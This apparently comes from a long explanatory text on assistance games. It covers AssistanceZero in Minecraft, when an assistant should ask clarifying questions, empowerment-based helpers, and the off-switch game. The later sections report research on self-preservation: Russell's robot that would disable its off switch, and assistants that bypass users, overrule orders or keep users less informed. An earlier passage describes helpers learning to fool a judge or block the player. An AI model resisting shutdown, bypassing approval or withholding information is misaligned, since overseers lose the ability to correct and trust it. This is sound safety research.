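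An assistant can also learn by watching someone in the middle of a task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake this pie and help with the next one.

In principle, assistance can't do worse than reward learning, because reward learning amounts to an assistance game in which the human communicates only in the first phase and the robot acts only in the second. Any plan open to the reward learner is therefore open to the assistant too. But this holds for the best possible plan of each kind, and Shah said that the paper did not consider how to find them. With limited computing power, a designer might get better results from two simple modules than from a poor approximation to one complicated plan.

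Some simulations favour assistance even with approximate planning. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) tested an assistant that advised simulated users on planning a day trip and managing stock, without knowing their goals or biases. The assistant did significantly better than systems that first elicited a reward and then made all the decisions. Part of its advantage may come from leaving the decisions to the user, rather than from learning and helping at the same time.

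### What the robot has to remember

Planning for two players with different information is usually far harder than planning for one. Each player has to consider everything the other might have seen, and how the other will act given everything the first might have seen. In the worst case, known algorithms for the general problem take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Assistance games avoid the worst of this because both players see the same states and actions, and only $\theta$ is hidden from the robot. Suppose a coordinator sees everything that both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.446, two paperclips if it is above 0.554, and otherwise one of each". The human applies the rule to $\theta$. The coordinator never sees $\theta$, but can infer something about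 it from what the human does.

The two-player game is now a problem for one decision-maker who can't see the whole state. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Each hidden state pairs an ordinary state with a value of $\theta$, so 100 ordinary states and 10 possible rewards make 1,000 hidden states.

The coordinator doesn't need to remember the whole history, because what happens next depends on the current state, $\theta$ and what the players do. The past matters only for what it reveals about $\theta$, which the robot's belief already contains. The same plan is therefore best after any two histories that lead to the same state and belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state and the robot's belief, with the human's policy also depending on $\theta$.

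The remaining difficulty is the number of rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, both can prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. A rule assigns one of these 4 actions to each recipe, so there are $4^2 = 16$ rules. Pairing each rule with each of the robot's 4 actions gives 64 options per step. With 10 recipes, there would be about 4.2 million.

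Malik and colleagues removed this growth. A plan for the robot already includes the robot's reply to everything the human might do. The human knows $\theta$, so the planner can calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly and ignore all the other rules. It then chooses only among the robot's 4 actions, however many recipes there are. They proved that this never discards the optimal plan, and it made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster.

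The method also works for people who make mistakes. The planner needs only the probability of each human action, and that probability must depend on how good the action is given the robot's plan. The Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often, meets this requirement.

In the solutions to these larger games, the human took actions that were worse in themselves but clearer as signals, so the robot learned faster. Exact planning still requires a lot of computation as tasks get longer, because the planner has to consider every belief the robot might reach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes it as still too slow to run while a robot is working, and *AssistanceZero* uses large-scale training instead.

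### When both sides must read a signal the same way

The other problem is that nobody can program the human, and a faster planner doesn't solve that. The optimal pair of policies is what two players would follow if they could agree on everything before the human learned $\theta$. Real users have no such agreement with the robot, and a signal works only if the robot interprets it as the person intended.

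*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how a literal reading can lead to a worse result. A human and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Each has one block left to place, and the human goes first. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 1/4.

The human wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. A robot using IRL reasons that someone building the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone building the tall one would do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises to

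$$\frac{\tfrac14 \times 1}{\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12} = 0.4.$$

That is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape. So the human has no move that leads to the wide shape, and the same is true whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because placing a block at the side is perfectly rational for both shapes.

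A robot that expects to be taught reasons further. Someone who wants the tall shape can start by placing a block on top, which is unambiguous and takes no extra effort. A cooperative person would do that, so a block placed at the side must mean that the person wants the wide shape.

The argument depends on the person allowing for occasional mistakes by the robot, which makes the clear move slightly safer. A literal robot that never made mistakes would build the tall shape after either move, so a person who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer the clear move. If the person expects very few mistakes, the difference is tiny, and only an almost perfectly rational person would act on it.

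The paper proves that one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The computation then takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. Its experiments covered only the block example. The paperclip game doesn't meet the proof's conditions, since three actions can't identify every value of $\theta$ and making one of each usually reduces the reward.

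Other researchers have worried that a robot that looks for signals will misread people who aren't sending any. The block example shows how much depends on this. If the wide shape really is the goal a quarter of the time, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Person signals | Person ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 100% | 62.5% |
| Robot uses IRL | 75% | 75% |

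The IRL robot always ends up with the tall shape, so it is right three times in four whatever the person does. The robot that expects signals goes wrong when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. On average, it does better than the IRL robot if more than a third of people signal, and worse otherwise. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues for the robot that expects signals because it at least responds to the person, who can learn to steer it. That argument is good for a robot someone uses every day, but weaker for one that each person uses only once.

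### Working out a code by trial and error

People who use a machine repeatedly can develop signals with it even if they start with none. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this in a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward that the assistant can observe. The preferences may change in any way that doesn't depend on what the players do.

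The players' success depends on how they compare with the best pair of policies in hindsight. The paper measures the gap as

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward they actually received. With $\alpha = 1$ they would be competing with the best pair itself, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ with half its reward.

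With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The assistant's policy is a list with one response for each human action, and the human picks the entry that best suits the current preference. A new entry adds less to a long list than to a short one. Algorithms that exploit these diminishing returns can get close to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward without checking every pair.

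The two players also have to learn separately. In the paper's solution, the human works out a good pair of policies from past preferences, follows the human policy in that pair and rarely changes it. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each action gives the highest reward, and adapts when the human switches policy. The gap at $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$ then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players begin with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the gap grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average loss takes only 4 times as many rounds.

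No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than $1 - 1/e$ with a gap that shrinks in this way, unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, because it would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The limit applies to the hardest games, and a particular game may allow much better results. A designer therefore shouldn't expect one general method to find the best conventions for every task, but can look for tasks with an easier structure, like that of the block example.

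The guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm and to know their own preference in every round. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops the assumption that people know what they want. Its simulated people are still learning which of several options they like best while a machine helps them choose. With a correct model of how they learn, the machine reduced regret for most kinds of learner. When it modeled them as knowing their preferences and making occasional mistakes, some did worse than they would have with no help.

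## Assistants that work out the user's goal as they help

The assistance games above had few possible goals, and an algorithm usually played the human. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested assistance games on a much larger problem and with real people. It used Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks.

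### A house that only the player can see

A player and a helper share a small world of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten types of block, including air. The player sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the helper sees only the blocks and what the player does. The helper can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

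The blueprints come from a collection of houses that people built in the game. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

An action earns a point if it reduces the number of blocks the player and helper still have to place or break to finish the house, and loses a point if it increases that number. The helper can do some useful work with little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the player has marked it out, but it needs to know much more to help with decorations.

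### Why ordinary RL learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it didn't help when it couldn't. A simulated player needed 200 block actions alone and 203 with the PPO helper.

The reward gave PPO little to learn from. It included points for the player's actions, which the helper could influence only indirectly. It also punished some sensible guesses. If a block is right with probability $p$ and a wrong one loses a point, the expected reward for placing it is

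$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so the helper should build only when it is more than 50% sure. An untrained helper is nearly always wrong, and the clearest lesson it can learn is to stop building. After that, it gets little practice at working out when a guess would be right.

The team tried rewarding the helper only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best version built 7% of the house and cut the player's actions to 191. But the team warned that rewarding a helper only for its own work could be dangerous, because the helper might learn to keep the player from building so it could place the blocks itself.

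### Predicting first, then planning

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and estimates four things:

- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house;
- what the player will do next;
- which helper actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come.

A tree search then uses these estimates to plan, much as AlphaGo Zero planned its moves. It tries a helper action, draws a player action from the network's prediction, and works out what the world would look like afterwards. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules for winning, but this helper can't see the blueprint, so it averages the reward over the houses it considers possible:

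$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\;\hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible house and $h'$ is the history including the simulated actions. The sum covers about $10^{400}$ houses, but each action changes only one block, so the program needs only the probabilities for that position. The program also updates its prediction of the house as the simulated player acts, so the search can account for what the helper would learn by waiting.

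The program picks the blueprint for each practice game, so it can train the house predictor directly on the right answer, which is a much clearer signal than a noisy total of points. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network also learns to choose the actions that the search selected.

With the same simulated player, the new helper built 27% of the house. The player's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house on average, compared with 71% for the player alone. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play. A version of the network without memory built nothing useful.

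### A simulated player from 18 recordings

The final assistant trained for about 8 million steps, far more than real players could provide, so it had to train with a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to make one.

Two of the models of human behavior were trained with RL and assumed that people play almost perfectly. One of these, trained with PPO, approximated the Boltzmann model. The other models learned from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. The people worked alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced Minecraft player's help in the other half.

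The table compares four of the models with real people. The prediction error measures how poorly each model predicted the actions of people building alone.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (PPO) | 12.23 | 96 | 100 |
| RL with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97 | 100 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17 | 71 |
| Cloning with search | 1.98 | 44 | 91 |
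| Real people | – | 42 | 95 |

The RL models finished nearly the whole house before real people were halfway through. They also predicted people's actions badly, probably because two players can build the same house in very different orders. A model can't predict from the reward alone which order a person will follow.

Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Its small errors accumulated, as they do for cloned drivers. Adding a search fixed most of these problems. The combined model searches for actions that earn reward, starting from those to which the cloned policy gives high probability. A single setting controls the balance between reward and imitation. The team chose a value that predicted people's actions well and matched their building speed. Waymo's engineers had no comparable check when they set the weight between imitation and safety.

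The team then trained a helper with each of the eight models and tested each helper with all eight. Cloning with search produced the best helpers, and the two RL models produced the worst. This is somewhat encouraging for designers who can't record many people, since 18 sessions were enough to improve on the usual assumption that users are near-perfect.

The chosen model's search assumes that the helper will do nothing, so the simulated player never plans to teach the helper. The helper could learn to read deliberate signals only if the people in the recordings happened to give them.

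### Against imitation, and with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their helper with two that learned by imitation. One predicted the player's next action and took it when confident, like code autocomplete tools. The other started from this model, then learned to copy the human helper in the recordings. All three worked with the improved simulated player.

| Helper | Player's block actions | Share of house built by helper (%) |
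|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player's next action | 240 | 2.3 |
| Copies a human helper | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation. The copying helper learned from only nine sessions of human help, although the team searched 540 combinations of training settings for it. AssistanceZero practiced for the equivalent of more than 5,000 full-length sessions. But being able to practice that much is also the practical argument for AssistanceZero, since simulated practice is much cheaper than recording expert helpers.

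The team then recruited 16 people. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the copying helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. None of the helpers had seen the house before. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the copying helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

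Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls one block too high. When the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant started breaking the others.

These results show that an assistance game can work with a huge number of goals. The study didn't compare it with training on human judgements, so the results don't show that it works better than that method. The team explains that such judgements are hard to make because more than half of a helper's actions are usually movements, and nobody can easily say whether one step left was better than one step up.

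The method also relies on knowing the goal during training. The training program can score every action because it also selects the blueprint. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. It might still learn to fool the judge, in which case the designer would again be optimising against a learned reward.

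### When is a question worth asking?

The Minecraft helper could only watch, but a language-model assistant can ask. The rule is the one the delivery robot used in the garden: ask when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the cost to the user. For a question $q$ with possible answers $o$, the benefit is

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\right] - \max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)],$$

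where $U(y)$ is how much the user values the response $y$. The first term is the value of the best response after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best response the assistant could give now.

Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's or the women's team. If the assistant is 80% sure the user means the men's, it will be right 80% of the time if it guesses and every time if it asks which team. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, asking adds 0.2 on average. The assistant should ask only if being asked would bother the user less than a 20% chance of a wrong answer.

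The calculation changes if the user can correct a mistake. Let answering a question and making a correction each cost the user $c$, and let a wrong action do damage $D$. Asking always costs $c$. Guessing costs $c + D$, but only one time in five. Asking is therefore better when

$$c < 0.2\,(c + D) \;\Leftrightarrow\; D > 4c.$$

A mistake about basketball does almost no damage if the user notices it, so the assistant should guess. If the assistant is about to delete a folder and is only 80% sure which one the user means, it should ask.

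An answer can reduce uncertainty without being useful, as with the household robot's question about Martians. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask about the table rather than the food.

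### Estimating the value before asking

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this calculation before every reply. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much better its response would be after each one. The assistant asks its best question if the estimated gain outweighs the downside of asking, and otherwise it acts without asking.

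One test used ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, the method gave more correct answers than assistants that simply reasoned about whether to ask a clarifying question. Methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many correct answers, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

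In another version of the test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With a small Llama model, the method then asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose for every other method. More reasoning did not replace this calculation, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when set to reason at length.

The other test involved cooking in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, the method only matched an assistant that always asked, but it used one-eleventh as many questions. The designers had set the penalty for a question close to zero, so the method probably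 asked so few because it estimated that most answers would change nothing.

Both tests used simulated users, although human checkers agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 answers. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because of the one it leads to. In the kitchen test, the assistant had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it had no chance to learn while working.

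### Telling the assistant what a question costs

The cost of a question varies between users and situations. A driver may prefer a quick exchange to a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer to read two answers and pick one. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore trained an assistant that receives the costs as an input. It could guess, ask or answer several interpretations at once. Its reward was

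$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer},$$

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

The assistant, a small Gemma model, practised with a simulated user under many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when each question carried a 20-point penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told the penalties but given no special training, asked more often when questions were penalised (50% of conversations) than when they were not (24%). Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often when questions were penalised, but it gave several answers at once too often.

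On ambiguous questions, the trained assistant scored 6.6 after penalties, while the untrained model scored 1.3 when it always answered directly. Training the model mainly to give better direct answers raised its score to 3.6, so a little under half of the gain did not come from deciding when to ask. A designer still has to find out a particular user's $\alpha$, which Berant and colleagues leave for later work.

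Training can also reward an assistant for asking informative questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored each question by how much the answer raised a model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. In simulated customer service, this improved the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

Their simulated user had to withhold its goal when asked vague questions. Otherwise, the assistant could earn a high reward without learning to ask good ones. In one comparison, they instead rewarded questions that a language model judged to be well written. This helped on shopping tasks like those in training, but on airline tasks the success rate fell from 14.3% to 8.0%.

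### Better questions for real people

The best evidence from real users comes from Pranav M R and colleagues. They removed up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and rewrote what was left as an ordinary request for a picture. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, earned reward for each missing detail that appeared in its final description.

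When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 13.6% with training and 14.8% without, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

The team then ran a preregistered study, with its plan published beforehand, of 456 rounds with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote the final description, and an image generator made a picture from it.

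| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches in less time and with fewer questions, though they read and wrote more. The last row shows how much the questions improved the picture, measured by a model that scores how similar two images are. That gain nearly doubled, but nobody asked participants whether they could see the difference.

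The assistant in this study asked a question every turn until the participant stopped it. The study is good evidence that training can teach an assistant what to ask, but it didn't test whether the assistant would stop at the right time. In simulations where the trained assistant decided when to stop, it usually stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested when to ask, but only with simulated users.

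### Helping without inferring a goal

A helper could also avoid the question of what the user wants and try to make more outcomes possible for them. *AvE* (2020) describes a helper that clears a person's path instead of carrying them to a goal. It measures the person's control over what happens next, which researchers call empowerment. In the version that later work uses, this is the mutual information between the person's actions $A$ and the state $S_H$ that follows $H$ steps later:

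$$E = I(A; S_H).$$

Suppose a person in a square picks one of four directions at random. If all four are open, the person's choice determines where they end up, and $E$ is 2 bits. If boxes block two directions, those two choices leave the person in the same place, and $E$ falls to 1.5 bits. If all four are blocked, $E$ is 0. A helper that maximises $E$ removes the boxes without having to know where the person wants to go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made this kind of objective easier to learn and tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

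Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. Its training examples come from human-written code. A language model estimates how likely each stretch of code is, and the example ends just before the token that would take that probability below a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three have a combined probability of 0.77 and all four have 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

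In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to the alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. The assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions. Training it required only existing code, with no ratings, simulated goals or tests.

The autocomplete-style helper in Minecraft similarly acted when it was confident of the player's next action, but it saved only 5 actions out of 245. One likely reason is that a player can place the same blocks in many orders, whereas programmers mostly write a line from left to right. AssistanceZero instead predicted the finished house, so it could place a block that the player might not have placed until 50 actions later.

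A helper that keeps one person's options open can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and a helper in small grid worlds with movable boxes. The helper learned to maximise the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the setup, the bystander ended up with less control than when the helper followed a reference policy, such as acting at random. The helper had no reason to harm the bystander, but its objective ignored how the boxes' positions affected anyone other than the user.

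More capable helpers didn't always do more damage, and the objective made a large difference. A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, but would have to decide how much it counts relative to the user's. The designer of a helper that infers the user's goal has to make a similar decision, because the user's reward may also leave other people out.

### When it pays to leave the goal with the user

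Building a helper like AssistanceZero takes a simulator, a large set of realistic goals and a believable model of the user. In Minecraft, AssistanceZero saved the simulated player about a quarter of their actions. The effort is most worthwhile when many people will use the helper for different goals, and when the early part of a task reveals a lot about the rest. For example, half a roof is good evidence of what the other half should look like. When a user wants only a single fact, the assistant has no actions to learn from, and it can ask one question or make a quick guess instead.

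According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a helper can use any algorithm to work out signals with people over repeated use, provided that the algorithm's average loss relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

Asking before acting is much easier to add to an existing assistant, and it is useful when a wrong action is hard to undo. Even a small doubt about the date justifies a question before the assistant books a non-refundable flight, but it can guess when drafting an email because the user can correct the draft. When most of the work is routine, an assistant that stops to ask at each real choice may be enough, and it doesn't need to estimate the user's goal.

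Users in the Minecraft and picture studies could look at the blueprint or photograph at any time, but someone redesigning their own kitchen has no such reference. They may ask for an island, see it in a drawing and realise they would rather have the space. If the assistant models the user as having a fixed goal, it will keep treating the original request as evidence that they want an island.

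## Leaving the decision to a person who may be wrong

An assistance game relies on people to correct the machine, as a homeowner who regrets asking for a kitchen island can still stop the builder. But the machine may have a reason to prevent the correction. Stuart Russell's usual example is a robot fetching coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the robot is sure that it should fetch the coffee, being switched off would lower its reward, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

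*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether a robot leaves its off switch enabled depends on how unsure it is of its goal and how good the person's decisions are.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It has three choices:

- act at once and bypass the person, which earns $U$;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
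- announce its plan and wait, after which the person either lets it act, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

Both players receive the same reward. A rational person who knows $U$ lets the robot act if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Without the person, the robot can only go by the average and earn $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. The gain from waiting is

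$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The delivery robot made the same calculation in the garden to work out the value of asking the owner a question.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 7, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone.

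The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning disabled the robot half the time it waited, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a robot accept being switched off by adjusting its reward, but this could at best make the robot indifferent, whereas uncertainty about $U$ gives it a positive reason to keep the switch.

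### How often can the person be wrong?

People press the wrong button sometimes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting in the example is worth

$$7(1-e) - 6e = 7 - 13e.$$

This is more than 1 as long as $e$ is below $6/13$, or about 46%. The robot should therefore wait even for a person who is only slightly better than a coin toss. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

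| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to wait for a person to decide. At best, when the person never errs, the robot loses nothing by waiting.

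A single error rate is a crude model of people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) allows for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) criticises that analysis for modelling an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option on purpose.

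Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used the logistic rule that chat reward models use for comparisons, so people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their person lets the robot act with probability

$$\pi_H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means noisier decisions. With $\beta = 10$, the person wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. In the first row of the table, waiting for this person is worth 4.4, so the robot waits. In the second row it is worth 6.8, and the robot earns more by ignoring the same person.

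For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_H'(U)\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the person's decision responds to $U$, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler's decisions hardly depend on whether the car is driving well, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

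A designer might strengthen deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this made the robot more willing to wait, but it also lowered the average reward. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because an overly uncertain robot is bad at deciding which one to propose.

### Obeying orders or inferred preferences

The ordinary orders people give machines can also be mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. In each round, a simulated person who sometimes makes mistakes orders one of ten actions, and the robot can carry out that action or a different one.

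The best robot chooses the action that scores highest under the mean of its belief. If its models are correct, its expected reward is at least as high as the obedient robot's, and the two behave identically only if the person never errs. Its advantage comes from combining evidence from many orders. If an owner has repeatedly sent the delivery robot on 5-minute detours around the flowers and now orders it across them to save 2 minutes, the new order is probably a mistake.

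But the flowers may also have died. In the model, preferences never change, so the robot would treat the owner's change of mind as an error. The more out-of-date evidence it had, the more likely it would be to overrule the owner.

Milli and colleagues tested a different flaw, in which the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If every reward the robot considers depends only on time, it will treat any order to take the longer way round the flowers as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still ended up doing better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

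A robot can act on the reward that best fits the person's orders, without any initial belief about the reward. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it will then obey a first order as long as some reward in its model makes that order the best choice, and it will take the same actions whatever level of human error it assumes. This simpler method may therefore be safer when the model is wrong.

Milli and colleagues turned the first property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its own method would have agreed with that order taken alone. If the method often disagrees, the robot's model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. The minutes-only robot would fail this test at the first few flower beds. With this test, robots that lacked features did better, and robots with complete models did as well as before.

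### When the machine knows more

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In the paper's main example, an assistant has to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

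| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 doesn't know which code is coming and always stops it, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A user with version 2.0 always allows it, so the average reward is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The pair does better if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0. The user can then infer from the wait that the code is for 2.0. The average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, although the assistant bypasses the user half the time.

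The assistant could also tell the user which code it has. The user would run the code only when it matched, for an average of $(3+5)/4 = 2$. In general, Garber and colleagues proved that whoever knows everything the other knows can make every decision without loss. So the person can keep the decision if the machine can pass on everything it has observed.

Partial improvements are less reliable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant waits with both kinds of code when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but with only one kind when the user knows the full number. The better-informed user can infer from the wait which kind of code the assistant has and make good use of that information, so the assistant bypasses them more often to make this inference possible. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less if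 they still can't convey everything.

Real users may infer nothing from a machine's decision to wait. Garber and colleagues found that giving such users more information can lower the shared reward, so a machine could have a reason to keep them less informed.

These strategies earn the highest possible reward by definition, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object to them. Garber and colleagues reply that the reward in the model may not capture everything the person wants. Their examples are very small and don't show how often such situations arise in practice. The most useful result is probably the simplest one, that a person asked for approval needs to know what the machine knows, which a request to "run the script?" doesn't tell them.

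### People who are still finding out what they like

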